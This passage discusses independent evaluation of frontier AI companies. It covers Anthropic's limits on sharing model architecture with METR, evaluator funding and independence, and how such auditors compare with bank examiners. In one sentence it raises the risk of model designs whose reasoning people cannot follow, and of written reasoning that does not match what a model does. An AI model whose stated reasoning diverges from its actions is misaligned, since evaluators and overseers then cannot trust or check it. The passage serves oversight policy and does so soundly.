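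Model architecture is the hardest exception. Anthropic normally withholds it from METR for fear of leaks, although *Clubic* reports that the company will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the reason is strong enough. The researchers OpenAI dismissed were worried about architectures that could make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow. An evaluator could still test whether a model's written reasoning matches what it does, but might not learn of a risky design until after the company had built it.

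Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they assess. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR accepts no money from AI companies and that critics compare private AI auditors to accountants with conflicts of interest.

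Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company. METR also has no legal right of entry, which NIOSH has when it conducts a Health Hazard Evaluation.
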